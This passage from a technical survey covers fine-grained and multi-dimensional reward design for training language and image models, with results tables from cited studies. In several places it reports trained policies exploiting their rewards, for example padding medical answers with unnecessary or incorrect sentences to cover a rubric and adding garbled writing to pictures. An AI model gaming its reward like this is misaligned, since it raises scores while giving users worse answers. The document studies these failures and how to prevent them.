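The sum of these rewards is the score before the first sentence minus the score of the finished text, because every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. Both versions therefore rank finished texts for a prompt in the same order, and differ only in when they give the reward.

| System | Toxicity (lower is better) | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
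|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence-level reward reduced toxicity by almost twice as much, in fewer training steps and with less damage to fluency. The toxicity figure is the score of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over prompts and three training runs.

The experiment used no new human feedback, and the detector that supplied the rewards also measured the result. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, so they were not long texts. The two systems used different penalties for drift, with $\beta$ at 0.3 for the holistic reward and 0.1 for the sentence-level one. Wu and colleagues chose these values to give similar fluency, but a weaker penalty leaves more room to reduce toxicity. This is still the better test of location, because the feedback itself is the same in both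 systems.

### Results on question answering

In question answering, the fine-grained system had the best scores for factual accuracy and completeness. The relevance and factual accuracy scores below are the shares of units that the reward models classified as error-free.

| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1,000 human answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
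| Trained on all the human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Holistic preferences added to the first system | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained rewards added to the first system | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

These scores are biased towards the fine-grained system, since it trained against the same reward models. But human judges supported the ranking. On 200 test questions, they marked fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages in the fine-grained system's answers than in the preference-trained system's. They also found its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

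Overall preference was much closer. Judges preferred the fine-grained system's answer in 30.5% of pairs and the holistic system's in 24.5%, and called the other 45% equal. That is 61 wins against 49, and two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time. A draw is still a respectable result for the fine-grained system, because the holistic system was trained directly on overall preference, but it isn't evidence that people would notice much difference between the two.

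The experiment also changed several things at once. The fine-grained system had information about where errors were, what type they were and how a corrected answer would look, and it used three reward models instead of one. To isolate the effect of location, we would need a system that scored relevance, facts and completeness once each for the whole answer, and to isolate the effect of error type, one that gave each sentence one overall score. The study includes neither, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the rise from 0.781 to 0.816.

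### Removing a reward and changing the weights

Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time to test how much each contributed. The scores come from the 500 development questions.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factual reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
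| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Each reward limited a shortcut that the others encouraged. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages, which made its answers very complete but mostly irrelevant. Without the factual reward, it answered directly but ignored the passages and made things up.

Smaller changes had milder effects. With the other two weights fixed, the researchers set the relevance weight to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

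| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

The formula helps explain the lengths. Suppose the policy adds a true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses. The factual model adds 0.5, and the relevance model subtracts its weight once for each clause. The extra sentence lowers the total reward by 0.3 when the weight is 0.4 and by 0.1 when it is 0.3, but raises it by 0.1 when the weight is 0.2. The choice of unit therefore matters as much as the choice of weight, because rewards that recur with every clause or sentence can reward a policy for writing more. A single score for the whole text does not create this risk in the same way.

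### What marking costs

Workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, including identifying missing information and writing the correction. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Comparing all six pairs of four answers also took about six minutes, and Wu and colleagues paid about $1.65 per question for either marking or comparing. Comparison therefore covered four times as many answers for the same time and money.

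The price depended on careful preparation. The researchers reviewed about 70 applicants, selected 15 workers, and kept checking their work. They also gave the workers a human-written reference answer for each question. Both methods benefited from this preparation, but a developer who wants sentence-level marks on an unfamiliar subject may need it more.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent evidence on annotation time. Annotators read pairs of long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. Most of the time is presumably spent reading, which both tasks require.

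Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on the exact passages to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the differences in highlighting are not real disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might well endorse each other's marks. If so, the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a sentence is good. Wu and colleagues' factual reward model treated sentences without marked errors as correct. Any reward model that does this needs annotators who mark every error.

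### Pairs that differ in one passage

CH-Wang and colleagues instead used the highlights to have the model rewrite its answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. They treated each version as better than the one before. The label on each pair can only concern the edit between the two versions. DPO compares how far training has raised the probability of each text, so the identical text before the edit cancels out, and the update comes from the edit and what follows it.

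The table gives Elo ratings, a scale on which higher-rated models win more often, from 263 human comparisons.

| Training pairs | Human Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by a person | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Single-edit steps, same number of pairs | 1620 |
| Single-edit steps, all pairs | 1634 |

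On the usual Elo scale, the lead of 169 points over ordinary ranked pairs means winning about 73% of comparisons. The confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points.

Localised pairs contributed little to that lead. With the same number of pairs, single-edit steps beat full rewrites, which change many passages at once, by only 8 points. Most of the gain seems to come from the rewriting, which produces better answers than the model would normally write. DPO sometimes collapsed on single-edit pairs because the texts differed so little, and the researchers had to use a related method designed for similar texts.

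### Sentences and dimensions together

In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) brought both kinds of detail into DPO. They split each answer into sentences and had GPT-4o score every sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each dimension. They then combined the five scores for sentence $k$ into a weighted sum, $r_k$.

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probability ratios of all the tokens in an answer. 2D-DPO calculates a separate sum, $\ell_k$, for each sentence and multiplies it by $r_k$. It then matches the highest-scoring sentences of the winning answer with the lowest-scoring sentences of the losing one, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each match:

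$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_{w,k}\,\ell_{w,k} - \beta\, r_{l,k}\,\ell_{l,k}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of sentences in the shorter answer, so the loss excludes weak sentences in a longer winner and strong sentences in a longer loser. The researchers also tested a version that scored sentences only for helpfulness, which roughly separates location in the text from the quality being judged.

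| Model and test | Before | DPO | Sentences, helpfulness only | Sentences, five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Arena-Hard win rate | 25.1% | 29.4% | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, MT-Bench score | 7.31 | 7.28 | 7.31 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard win rate | 25.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench score | 7.25 | 7.20 | 7.34 | 7.44 |
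| Llama-3-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard win rate | 3.0% | 3.7% | – | 6.9% |

On both instruction-tuned models, each added layer of detail improved the Arena-Hard win rate by less than a percentage point, with margins of error of about two points. The order is the same in every row, which suggests a real but small effect. The gain over DPO was clearer for the much weaker model in the last row. Li and colleagues also found that the training methods differed little on correctness and safety, perhaps because Qwen2's earlier training had already covered both.

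GPT-4o's sentence scores add new information as well as dividing the original preference label among sentences. 2D-DPO was trained on a strong model's scores for each sentence, while DPO was trained only on which answer won. A fairer control would give DPO an overall rating from GPT-4o too. Another GPT-4 model judged the results, so the scorer and the judge may have similar biases. Some qualities also don't divide neatly by sentence. Completeness, for example, usually rises as an answer goes on, however good or bad the latest sentence is.

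### Spreading one reward without new labels

Other methods keep the holistic reward model and infer which passages influenced its score. They need no extra annotation, so developers could apply them to existing comparison data.

A reward model does not automatically reveal which passage earned the label. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show the problem with simulated robots in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model that scores a movement by adding up the rewards for its steps. The fitted rewards were almost the same for every step, even though a few steps had decided the outcome. The loss depends only on the totals, so once the better movement has the higher total, training does little to identify which steps made it better. They then gave more weight to steps that resemble an expert's demonstration. On one task,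 closing a box, this raised the success rate from 1.6% to 46.8% with 100 preference labels, but the demonstration is itself a form of step-by-step feedback.

For language models, researchers have tried several sources of clues:

- The reward model's attention. A method called ABC gives more of the reward to tokens on which the reward model places more attention weight. High attention need not mean that a token caused the score.
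- The reward model's internal states. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes RED, which uses linear regression on these states to estimate each token's contribution.
- Removing or replacing parts of the text. SCAR uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each part adds to the total across different combinations of the other parts.
- The policy's own probabilities. As *ARCA* (2026) explains, a method called RTO first trains a model with DPO, then uses the change in each token's log probability as its reward.

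Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that going straight to tokens can make training worse. People judge claims and sentences, and a noisy overall score contains no reliable information about each word. Their method first replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the reward changes. From these changes it calculates a positive influence $u_i$ for every sentence and divides the total reward in proportion:

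$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R(x)$$

A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

With Gemma-2-9B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method beat ordinary RLHF in 53% of comparisons and lost in 36.5%. It won 51.5% and lost 38% against ABC. Training was also more stable than with token-level rewards alone, where it sometimes collapsed at high learning rates.

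The results do not clearly favour sentences as the best unit for quality. The full method beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, a wider margin than it had over either ordinary RLHF or the token-only version. But when a reward model served as a second judge, the sentence-only version came closest to the full method. Sentences seem to help with stability, but their effect on answer quality is uncertain.

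Because every $u_i$ is positive, the formula also gives all the sentences in an answer rewards with the same sign. If a good canal explanation earns +1, the sentence with the reversed gates still gets a positive reward, though a smaller one. Fine-Grained RLHF would give that sentence a negative factual reward if its reward model detected the error.

Giving some tokens positive credit and others negative credit does not necessarily help. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) spreads the reward for a reasoning step over its tokens according to their influence on the score. A version that rewarded tokens for raising the score and penalised them for lowering it did worse than one that used only the size of the influence. Estimates of which tokens mattered may be more reliable than estimates of whether they helped or hurt.

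Accurate placement can still matter a lot. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) trains models on several rewards at once and uses the model's own calculations to find the tokens relevant to each reward. 80% of a reward's signal fell on 26% to 29% of the tokens when the models wrote database queries, and on 13% to 15% when they called software tools. Shuffling the token weights within each response removed the whole gain over the baseline, so the gain came from where the rewards landed. These rewards measured things such as format and whether a query worked, which are much less ambiguous than a preference between two essays.

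None of these methods can recover a reason that the reward model never learned. If annotators chose an explanation for its confident tone, a perfect division of the reward would credit the confident phrases.

### Are labels on whole texts enough?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) present the strongest case against step-by-step labels in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They compare a learner that sees the true reward of every step (process supervision) with one that sees only the total (outcome supervision). They prove that, under standard assumptions, the second learner needs more data by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, contrary to the usual view that it needs vastly more.

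Their method is simple. Take a set of candidate reward functions that score individual steps, and choose the one whose totals best fit the recorded totals. If the set contains the true function, then with high probability

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/p)}{n}}$$

The left side is the error in estimating the average reward of a policy $\pi$. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of labelled outputs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate functions and $p$ is the allowed chance of failure. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation and how often the data contain it. For a fixed error, the number of labels in this guarantee grows with the cube of $H$, so going from 5 steps to 20 multiplies it by 64.

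Totals can reveal the rewards of separate steps if the steps appear in varied combinations. An error of +1 on one step can hide an error of −1 on the next, but if the first step also appears in the data with other continuations, the errors will not cancel there, and the totals will look wrong. Conjoint analysis uses the same principle to recover a judge's weights from varied pairs.

The result extends to pairwise comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the error bound is multiplied by $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards. This factor is about 7 for a range of 1 and about 12,000 for a range of 4. It grows quickly because when one output almost always wins, comparisons give little information about the size of the reward gap.

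Coverage is the main issue for language models. Suppose a text has ten sentences, each with two versions that appear equally often and independently in the data, and the new policy always writes the first version. If a step's situation is just its position in the text, each step the new policy takes is twice as common under that policy as in the data, so $C$ is 2. But the complete text of ten first versions is 1,024 times as common under the new policy as in the data.

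A language model's situation normally includes everything it has written so far. At the last sentence, the situation is the whole text, so $C$ becomes 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that, at the token level, step coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole outputs. The theorem's comparison still holds, because a learner with step labels faces the same coverage problem in the worst case, but both guarantees are too weak to be very useful for long texts. We could shrink $C$ by using a reward for each sentence that doesn't depend on earlier sentences, but it then couldn't penalise a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last.

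The answer also changes when the learner gathers its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals when good coverage is possible. They also construct a problem with only two steps where the number of attempts needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, $d$. With a reward for each step, roughly $d^2$ attempts are enough for a given accuracy. They also show that fitting a reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely in the worst case, because the learner may never try the outputs that would reveal the reward model's mistakes.

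Developers can sometimes derive step rewards from outcomes. They stop after a sentence, let a model finish the text several times and average the final scores. The sentence's advantage is the change in that average from before the sentence to after it. Jia and colleagues prove that training on exact advantages leads to the same best policy as training on the true reward. Training on the average itself, instead of the change, can lead to a worse policy. The method is practical when a program or reward model can score many continuations quickly, but not when annotators would have to read dozens of endings for every sentence.

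For human labels, then, the theorem removes the argument that passages should be marked because whole-text labels necessarily require exponentially more data. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step labels probably reflects the limits of current algorithms. But better algorithms would not make the extra comparisons cheaper, and the theorem counts labels without considering what each one costs.

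It also assumes that the recorded verdict reflects every step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that, with outcome supervision, the only evidence about whether a step was correct is the difference it makes to the final result. An error that annotators overlook, like the reversed gates, therefore has almost no effect on their comparisons. Asking them to check each sentence might reveal it. But people who mark passages also miss errors, so their marks are not the true step rewards that the theorem gives to the learner with process supervision.

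## Scoring each dimension separately and combining the scores

Marks on separate sentences show where an answer went wrong, but developers still have to decide which qualities to reward and how much each one matters. Many reward models therefore score each dimension separately. Training needs a single number for each output, so developers must then combine the scores. This step, called scalarisation, can lose much of the detail in a good set of scores.

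### One scoring head per dimension

A multi-attribute reward model has several scoring layers, called heads, each of which scores a different dimension. Developers usually train the heads by minimising the squared difference between the heads' scores and annotators' ratings.

HelpSteer2 is a well-known set of about 20,000 responses that people rated on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on these ratings with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model. ArmoRM's heads were trained on about 585,000 examples, and its gating network, which sets the weight of each attribute, was trained on about a million. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 90.4% and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on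 HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%.

These models need ratings on every attribute, which are harder to collect than choices between two responses. AI models can supply more ratings, but Zhang and colleagues consider those less reliable.

### Holistic and per-dimension labels in one model

Their remedy is to put a holistic head and several attribute heads on the same language model and train them together. The loss adds the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons to the squared error on ratings:

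$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W_M^\top f(x,y) - a \big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the model's internal representation of a response, $w_S$ is the holistic head, $W_M$ contains the attribute heads, and $a$ is the list of ratings. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses.

Both kinds of head use the same representation, so training on one kind of label can also improve predictions of the other. Training on ratings encourages the representation to separate qualities that a holistic label mixes. Comparisons are plentiful, and they help the model tell good responses from bad when ratings are scarce. The table gives RewardBench accuracy with Gemma 2B as the language model. UltraFeedback, the larger set of ratings, contains 240,000 responses rated by GPT models.

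| Training data | Head | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 ratings | Holistic | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 ratings | Average of attributes | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback ratings | Holistic | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback ratings | Average of attributes | 50.6% | 63.6% |

Joint training gives each head more data, but the amount of data does not fully explain the gains. Adding HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses to 40,000 comparisons produced a better holistic head (71.0% on RewardBench) than using ten times as many comparisons alone (68.2%). With the larger Mistral 7B model and the smaller data sets, joint training raised the attribute heads' average from 66.0% to 79.9%. But RewardBench tests overall choices, so these gains do not show that any one attribute's score became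 more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a link between the holistic score $r_s$ and the average attribute score $r_m$. If good overall quality tends to go with good attributes, then after training has converged

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. A high holistic score therefore guarantees a minimum for the average attribute, but one attribute can still be very poor. The guarantee also means little if $\varepsilon$ is large or $c$ is close to zero, both of which the theorem allows.

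The researchers then tested whether joint training makes a reward harder to exploit. They trained policies with PPO, or picked the highest-reward response out of up to 405, using prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. They used a larger reward model as the standard for true quality. With Gemma 2B, quality by that standard kept rising under the joint model in both tests. Averaging the scores of separately trained holistic and attribute models helped under PPO but did worse than an ordinary reward model at picking the best of many responses, because the attribute model was weak. The joint model's holistic head worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads. Training a reward model on ratings of separate dimensions can therefore improve the reward even when only the holistic score is used.

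### Naming the criterion in the instructions

Separate heads fix the list of dimensions in advance, but a reward model that reads the criterion as part of its input can judge outputs on any dimension someone can describe. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

The researchers trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 248,000 ordinary comparisons and 69,000 based on a stated criterion. For the criterion-based data, GPT-4o read an existing pair of responses and wrote a preference that would favour one of them. Three other AI models checked that the label followed from the stated preference. For the test set, three annotators wrote criteria themselves and labelled each pair as a win for one response or a tie. The researchers discarded 23% of the cases for invalid criteria, then another 15% for conflicting labels,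 and kept 3,725 pairs across nine tasks.

The full model chose correctly among the three outcomes 65.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the model it started from. Without the criterion-wise data, accuracy was 58.7%. Most of the benefit came in tasks with written answers. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.3% on text responses and from 55.7% to 70.6% on answers to questions about audio clips. On pictures generated from text, it fell from 59.1% to 58.4%, although the training data included about 17,000 criterion-wise pairs of pictures. Telling this model which quality to judge made little difference when it had not become better at detecting that quality.

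### Checklists of yes or no questions

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, broke down the judgement of pictures and videos into small questions. Their checklist has 61 yes or no questions for an image and 64 for a video, covering qualities such as composition, fidelity and physical realism. Trained annotators answered about 5 million questions on 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, with a consistency of about 89%. The researchers then fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer the same questions and combined its answers in a weighted sum:

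$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{yes}]$$

The weights come from a logistic regression on human choices between pairs, the same principle as conjoint analysis. Because an AI model supplies the features, the regression can include qualities that a conventional program couldn't count. Anyone can also see how much each answer added to the score.

The checklist helped most with video. On six-second clips, it matched human choices 72.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the best rival. The test clips came from the same three generators as the generated training clips, which may have raised its score. On images, it led by only 59.5% to 57.6%, and on an older image test it trailed the best rival, 81.7% to 83.5%.

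The weights are the same for every prompt, so a question about hands counts as much in a landscape as in a portrait. The sum also leaves out any interaction between the qualities. For video, the researchers estimated 64 weights from only 1,795 labelled pairs.

### Rubrics with levels and examples

A yes or no answer doesn't record how well an output does on a dimension. In *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), annotators used a written rubric to score generated pictures from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on four dimensions: match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Each whole-number level came with 15 to 20 example pictures. After scoring each picture by itself, annotators refined the scores by comparing pictures with the same prompt and the same level, and moved them half a point if they could see a difference.

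The example pictures alone would fill about 307,000 tokens, too many for a reward model to process each time. The researchers instead trained a 27-billion-parameter teacher to reason about a picture and then assign a probability to each possible score. The reward is the average of that distribution. If the teacher wrote down a single score, 3.8 and 4.2 might both become 4 and training would lose the difference. The loss also pushes the gap between two pictures' predicted scores to match the gap in their human scores, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss always pushes the gap wider.

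A 9-billion-parameter student learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities without writing out reasoning, which cut the output from about 750 tokens to one. The teacher agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time and the student 88.6%. The same small model reached 74.6% when trained directly on human scores. Jin and colleagues then used the student to train an image generator. In a blind test on 400 prompts, annotators preferred the new pictures to the old ones by a margin of 41.3 percentage points. The test did not include a generator trained using holistic labels, so it does not show how much the four separate scores contributed.

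### What a weighted sum hides

With a weighted sum, a large gain on one dimension can offset a loss on another. Xu and colleagues saw this when they trained a video generator with DPO, choosing the winner and loser in each pair by total checklist score. The total rose from 4.303 to 4.515, but alignment with the prompt fell from 1.733 to 1.697 and the motion score fell from 0.053 to 0.034.

Human labels can cause similar shifts. Xu and colleagues applied the checklist to 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public set of human choices between generated pictures. They compared the chosen and rejected pictures on 18 narrower dimensions and found skews on several. An image generator trained on Pick-a-Pic with DPO also showed skews in its pictures for the same 10,000 prompts.

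A sum can also give the same score to outputs with opposite strengths. Suppose GRPO samples four canal answers and a reward model scores the text and the picture of each from 1 to 5. The table shows the advantages under three ways of combining the scores.

| Answer | Text | Picture | Plain sum | Sum, picture scores multiplied by 10 | Each dimension normalised, then summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
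| A | 5 | 2 | +0.82 | −0.68 | +0.82 |
| B | 2 | 5 | +0.82 | +1.63 | +0.82 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | −1.63 | −0.94 | −1.63 |

Under the plain sum, A and B receive the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces A's poor picture as strongly as its excellent text, and B's poor text as strongly as its excellent picture. The reward model scored the two dimensions correctly, but the policy was trained only on their sum.

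Different weights would give A and B different combined scores, but would still favour one whole output over the other. For the policy to learn to combine A's text with B's picture, training has to apply each score to the part of the output responsible for it.

### Normalising each reward separately

Multiplying the picture scores by 10 gives A a negative advantage even though it has the best text. Real rewards often have such mismatched scales. One may be a fraction between 0 and 1 and another an unbounded score from a reward model. A method called GDPO normalises each reward before adding them:

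$$z^{(k)} = \frac{r^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}$$

Here $r^{(k)}$ is an output's score on reward $k$, and $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\sigma^{(k)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) calculate both over a whole training batch. For simplicity, the last column of the table uses only the four answers, and multiplying the picture scores by 10 doesn't change its values.

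A and B still tie, because the method is a weighted sum in which each weight is one divided by the reward's spread. Normalisation also discards the original size of the differences. If the pictures in a batch were almost equally good, it would enlarge their small, perhaps random differences until they counted as much as large differences in accuracy.

Ordinary GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so in a group of two the winner gets +1 whether it leads on one dimension or on all of them. In their final normalisation, Ban and colleagues divide by the spread of the whole batch instead, so a response that wins on several dimensions gets a larger advantage.

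### Training only on pairs that one output dominates

To avoid trade-offs between dimensions, Xu and colleagues keep a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension. In their test, 28% of the pairs chosen by total score failed this condition. Training on pairs that met it raised the total score to 4.573, compared with 4.515 for ordinary DPO, and prompt alignment rose to 1.766 instead of falling. Motion still fell from 0.053 to 0.042, so applying the condition to the training pairs does not guarantee that every dimension improves. Pair selection and the scoring of results both used the same checklist model.

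The rule discards the evidence of trade-offs, and it also discards more pairs as dimensions are added. If five dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one output would win on all of them in about 6% of pairs. With nine dimensions, the figure would be 0.4%. Real dimensions tend to be correlated, so the losses are smaller, but in one set of picture comparisons judged in five ways, a filter for conflict-free pairs still discarded 82% of the data.

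### Telling the model which dimensions each output won

That figure comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, who looked for a way to use the conflicting pairs. They give the image generator a list of results during training, such as "win" on aesthetics and "lose" on match to the prompt. With $\gamma_i$ equal to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the target becomes

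$$P(A \succ B \mid \gamma) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \gamma_i\,\big(r_i(A) - r_i(B)\big)\Big)$$

In the original pair of canal answers, A trails only on the picture, and the ordinary weighted gap is 0.27. Conditioning flips the sign of the picture term, so the gap becomes $(2 + 1.5 + 0.3)/3 \approx 1.27$. The model learns that A fits the description "better text, worse picture, better audio". Training on the same pair with the description reversed teaches it that B fits the reversed description. At generation time, the developer asks the model for an answer that is better on every dimension.

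Jang and colleagues used the human label and four automatic scorers as their five dimensions. The table shows how often pictures from each trained model beat those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to six automatic scorers. Two of these, ImageReward and MPS, were not used in training.

| Training | Average of six scorers | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, human labels | 66.7% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
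| DPO, conflict-free pairs only | 78.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 59.0% | 56.6% | 61.9% |
| Conditioned on the human label only | 73.5% | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| Conditioned on all five results | 81.1% | 82.9% | 76.7% |
| Conditioned, conflicting pairs only | 77.0% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Conditioning made conflicting pairs useful, since a model trained only on them still beat ordinary DPO. But nearly half of the gain over DPO appeared when the model received only the human label, so the extra modules and the steering at generation must account for part of the improvement. Conditioning beat simple filtering by 3.7 points on ImageReward but by almost nothing on MPS, and it did worse than both ordinary and filtered DPO on CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

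The method keeps only the direction of each difference, not its size, so it records a narrow win on audio and an overwhelming win on text both as wins.

### Gates and vetoes

Another approach is to apply some rewards only under certain conditions. Ban and colleagues combine three rewards for image generation. The first is a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena's image comparisons. The second is a prompt-specific checklist of what the picture should contain. The third checks for unwanted additions, and a gate turns it on only when the user wants the prompt followed strictly. A request for "a country road in an Impressionist style" allows flowers, so penalising them would be a mistake.

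They also looked through 205 failures of a trained model and found two ways in which it had exploited the reward. It added garbled writing to pictures, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style. Detectors for these faults act as vetoes on the preference reward:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If a detector finds a fault, $v$ is 1 and a positive preference reward becomes zero, but a negative reward does not change. A picture with no detected faults gets no bonus, so the policy cannot raise its reward just by passing the detectors' checks.

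The table shows how often an AI judge preferred pictures from a trained FLUX.2 model to the original model's. The researchers tried their own preference model and PickScore, a public one.

| Rewards | With the Arena preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Both | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Both, plus gated check for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
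| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the weights of the last two models | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Neither the preference reward nor the checklist was enough alone. The preference reward kept rising in training after picture quality had stopped improving, and the checklist alone made the pictures worse than the original model's. Applying the check for unwanted additions to every prompt lowered the win rate with the Arena model from 64.2% to 60.5%. Turning the vetoes into ordinary added rewards lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 52.6%. The vetoes alone did not raise the overall win rate, but averaging the two models' weights did. These ablations do not cover separate normalisation, so its share of the gain is unknown.

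Ban and colleagues ran each experiment once and chose the best checkpoint using the same prompts on which they report results, which inflates the figures. Votes by real users support the overall result, though. The trained model's Arena rating was 69 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. The win rate also kept rising with more holistic data. With the first three rewards, it was 53.7% when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

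A gate discards a reward whenever its condition isn't met. A veto rejects a picture no matter how good it is in other ways, and it stops only the faults that someone has already found.

### When a policy learns to satisfy the rubric

A common reward for written answers is the weighted share of rubric criteria that an AI judge marks as satisfied. A model can still exploit the total even though each criterion is judged separately. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with this reward. The model covered more of the rubric by writing far longer answers with more unnecessary and incorrect sentences.

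In the researchers' data set, 90.2% of the criteria require something to be present and only 8.6% require something to be absent, so including more material almost always helps the score. The researchers call this a recall reward and add a matching measure of precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge matches each one to the criteria it helps to satisfy. Every criterion has one credit, which its matching sentences share equally. If three sentences all say that a lock gate opens only when the water levels match, each earns a third of a credit. Sentences below a threshold count as unnecessary. The reward, called FORK, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a weighted harmonic mean:

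$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, an answer with recall of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, while a plain average would give it 0.5. A high score on one measure therefore can't fully make up for a low score on the other. With the plain average in training, recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2% and precision rose by only about two points.

The table shows results on medical questions, judged by GPT-5.4.

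| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length compared with original | Preferred to original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, plus criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| One holistic preference by an AI judge | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

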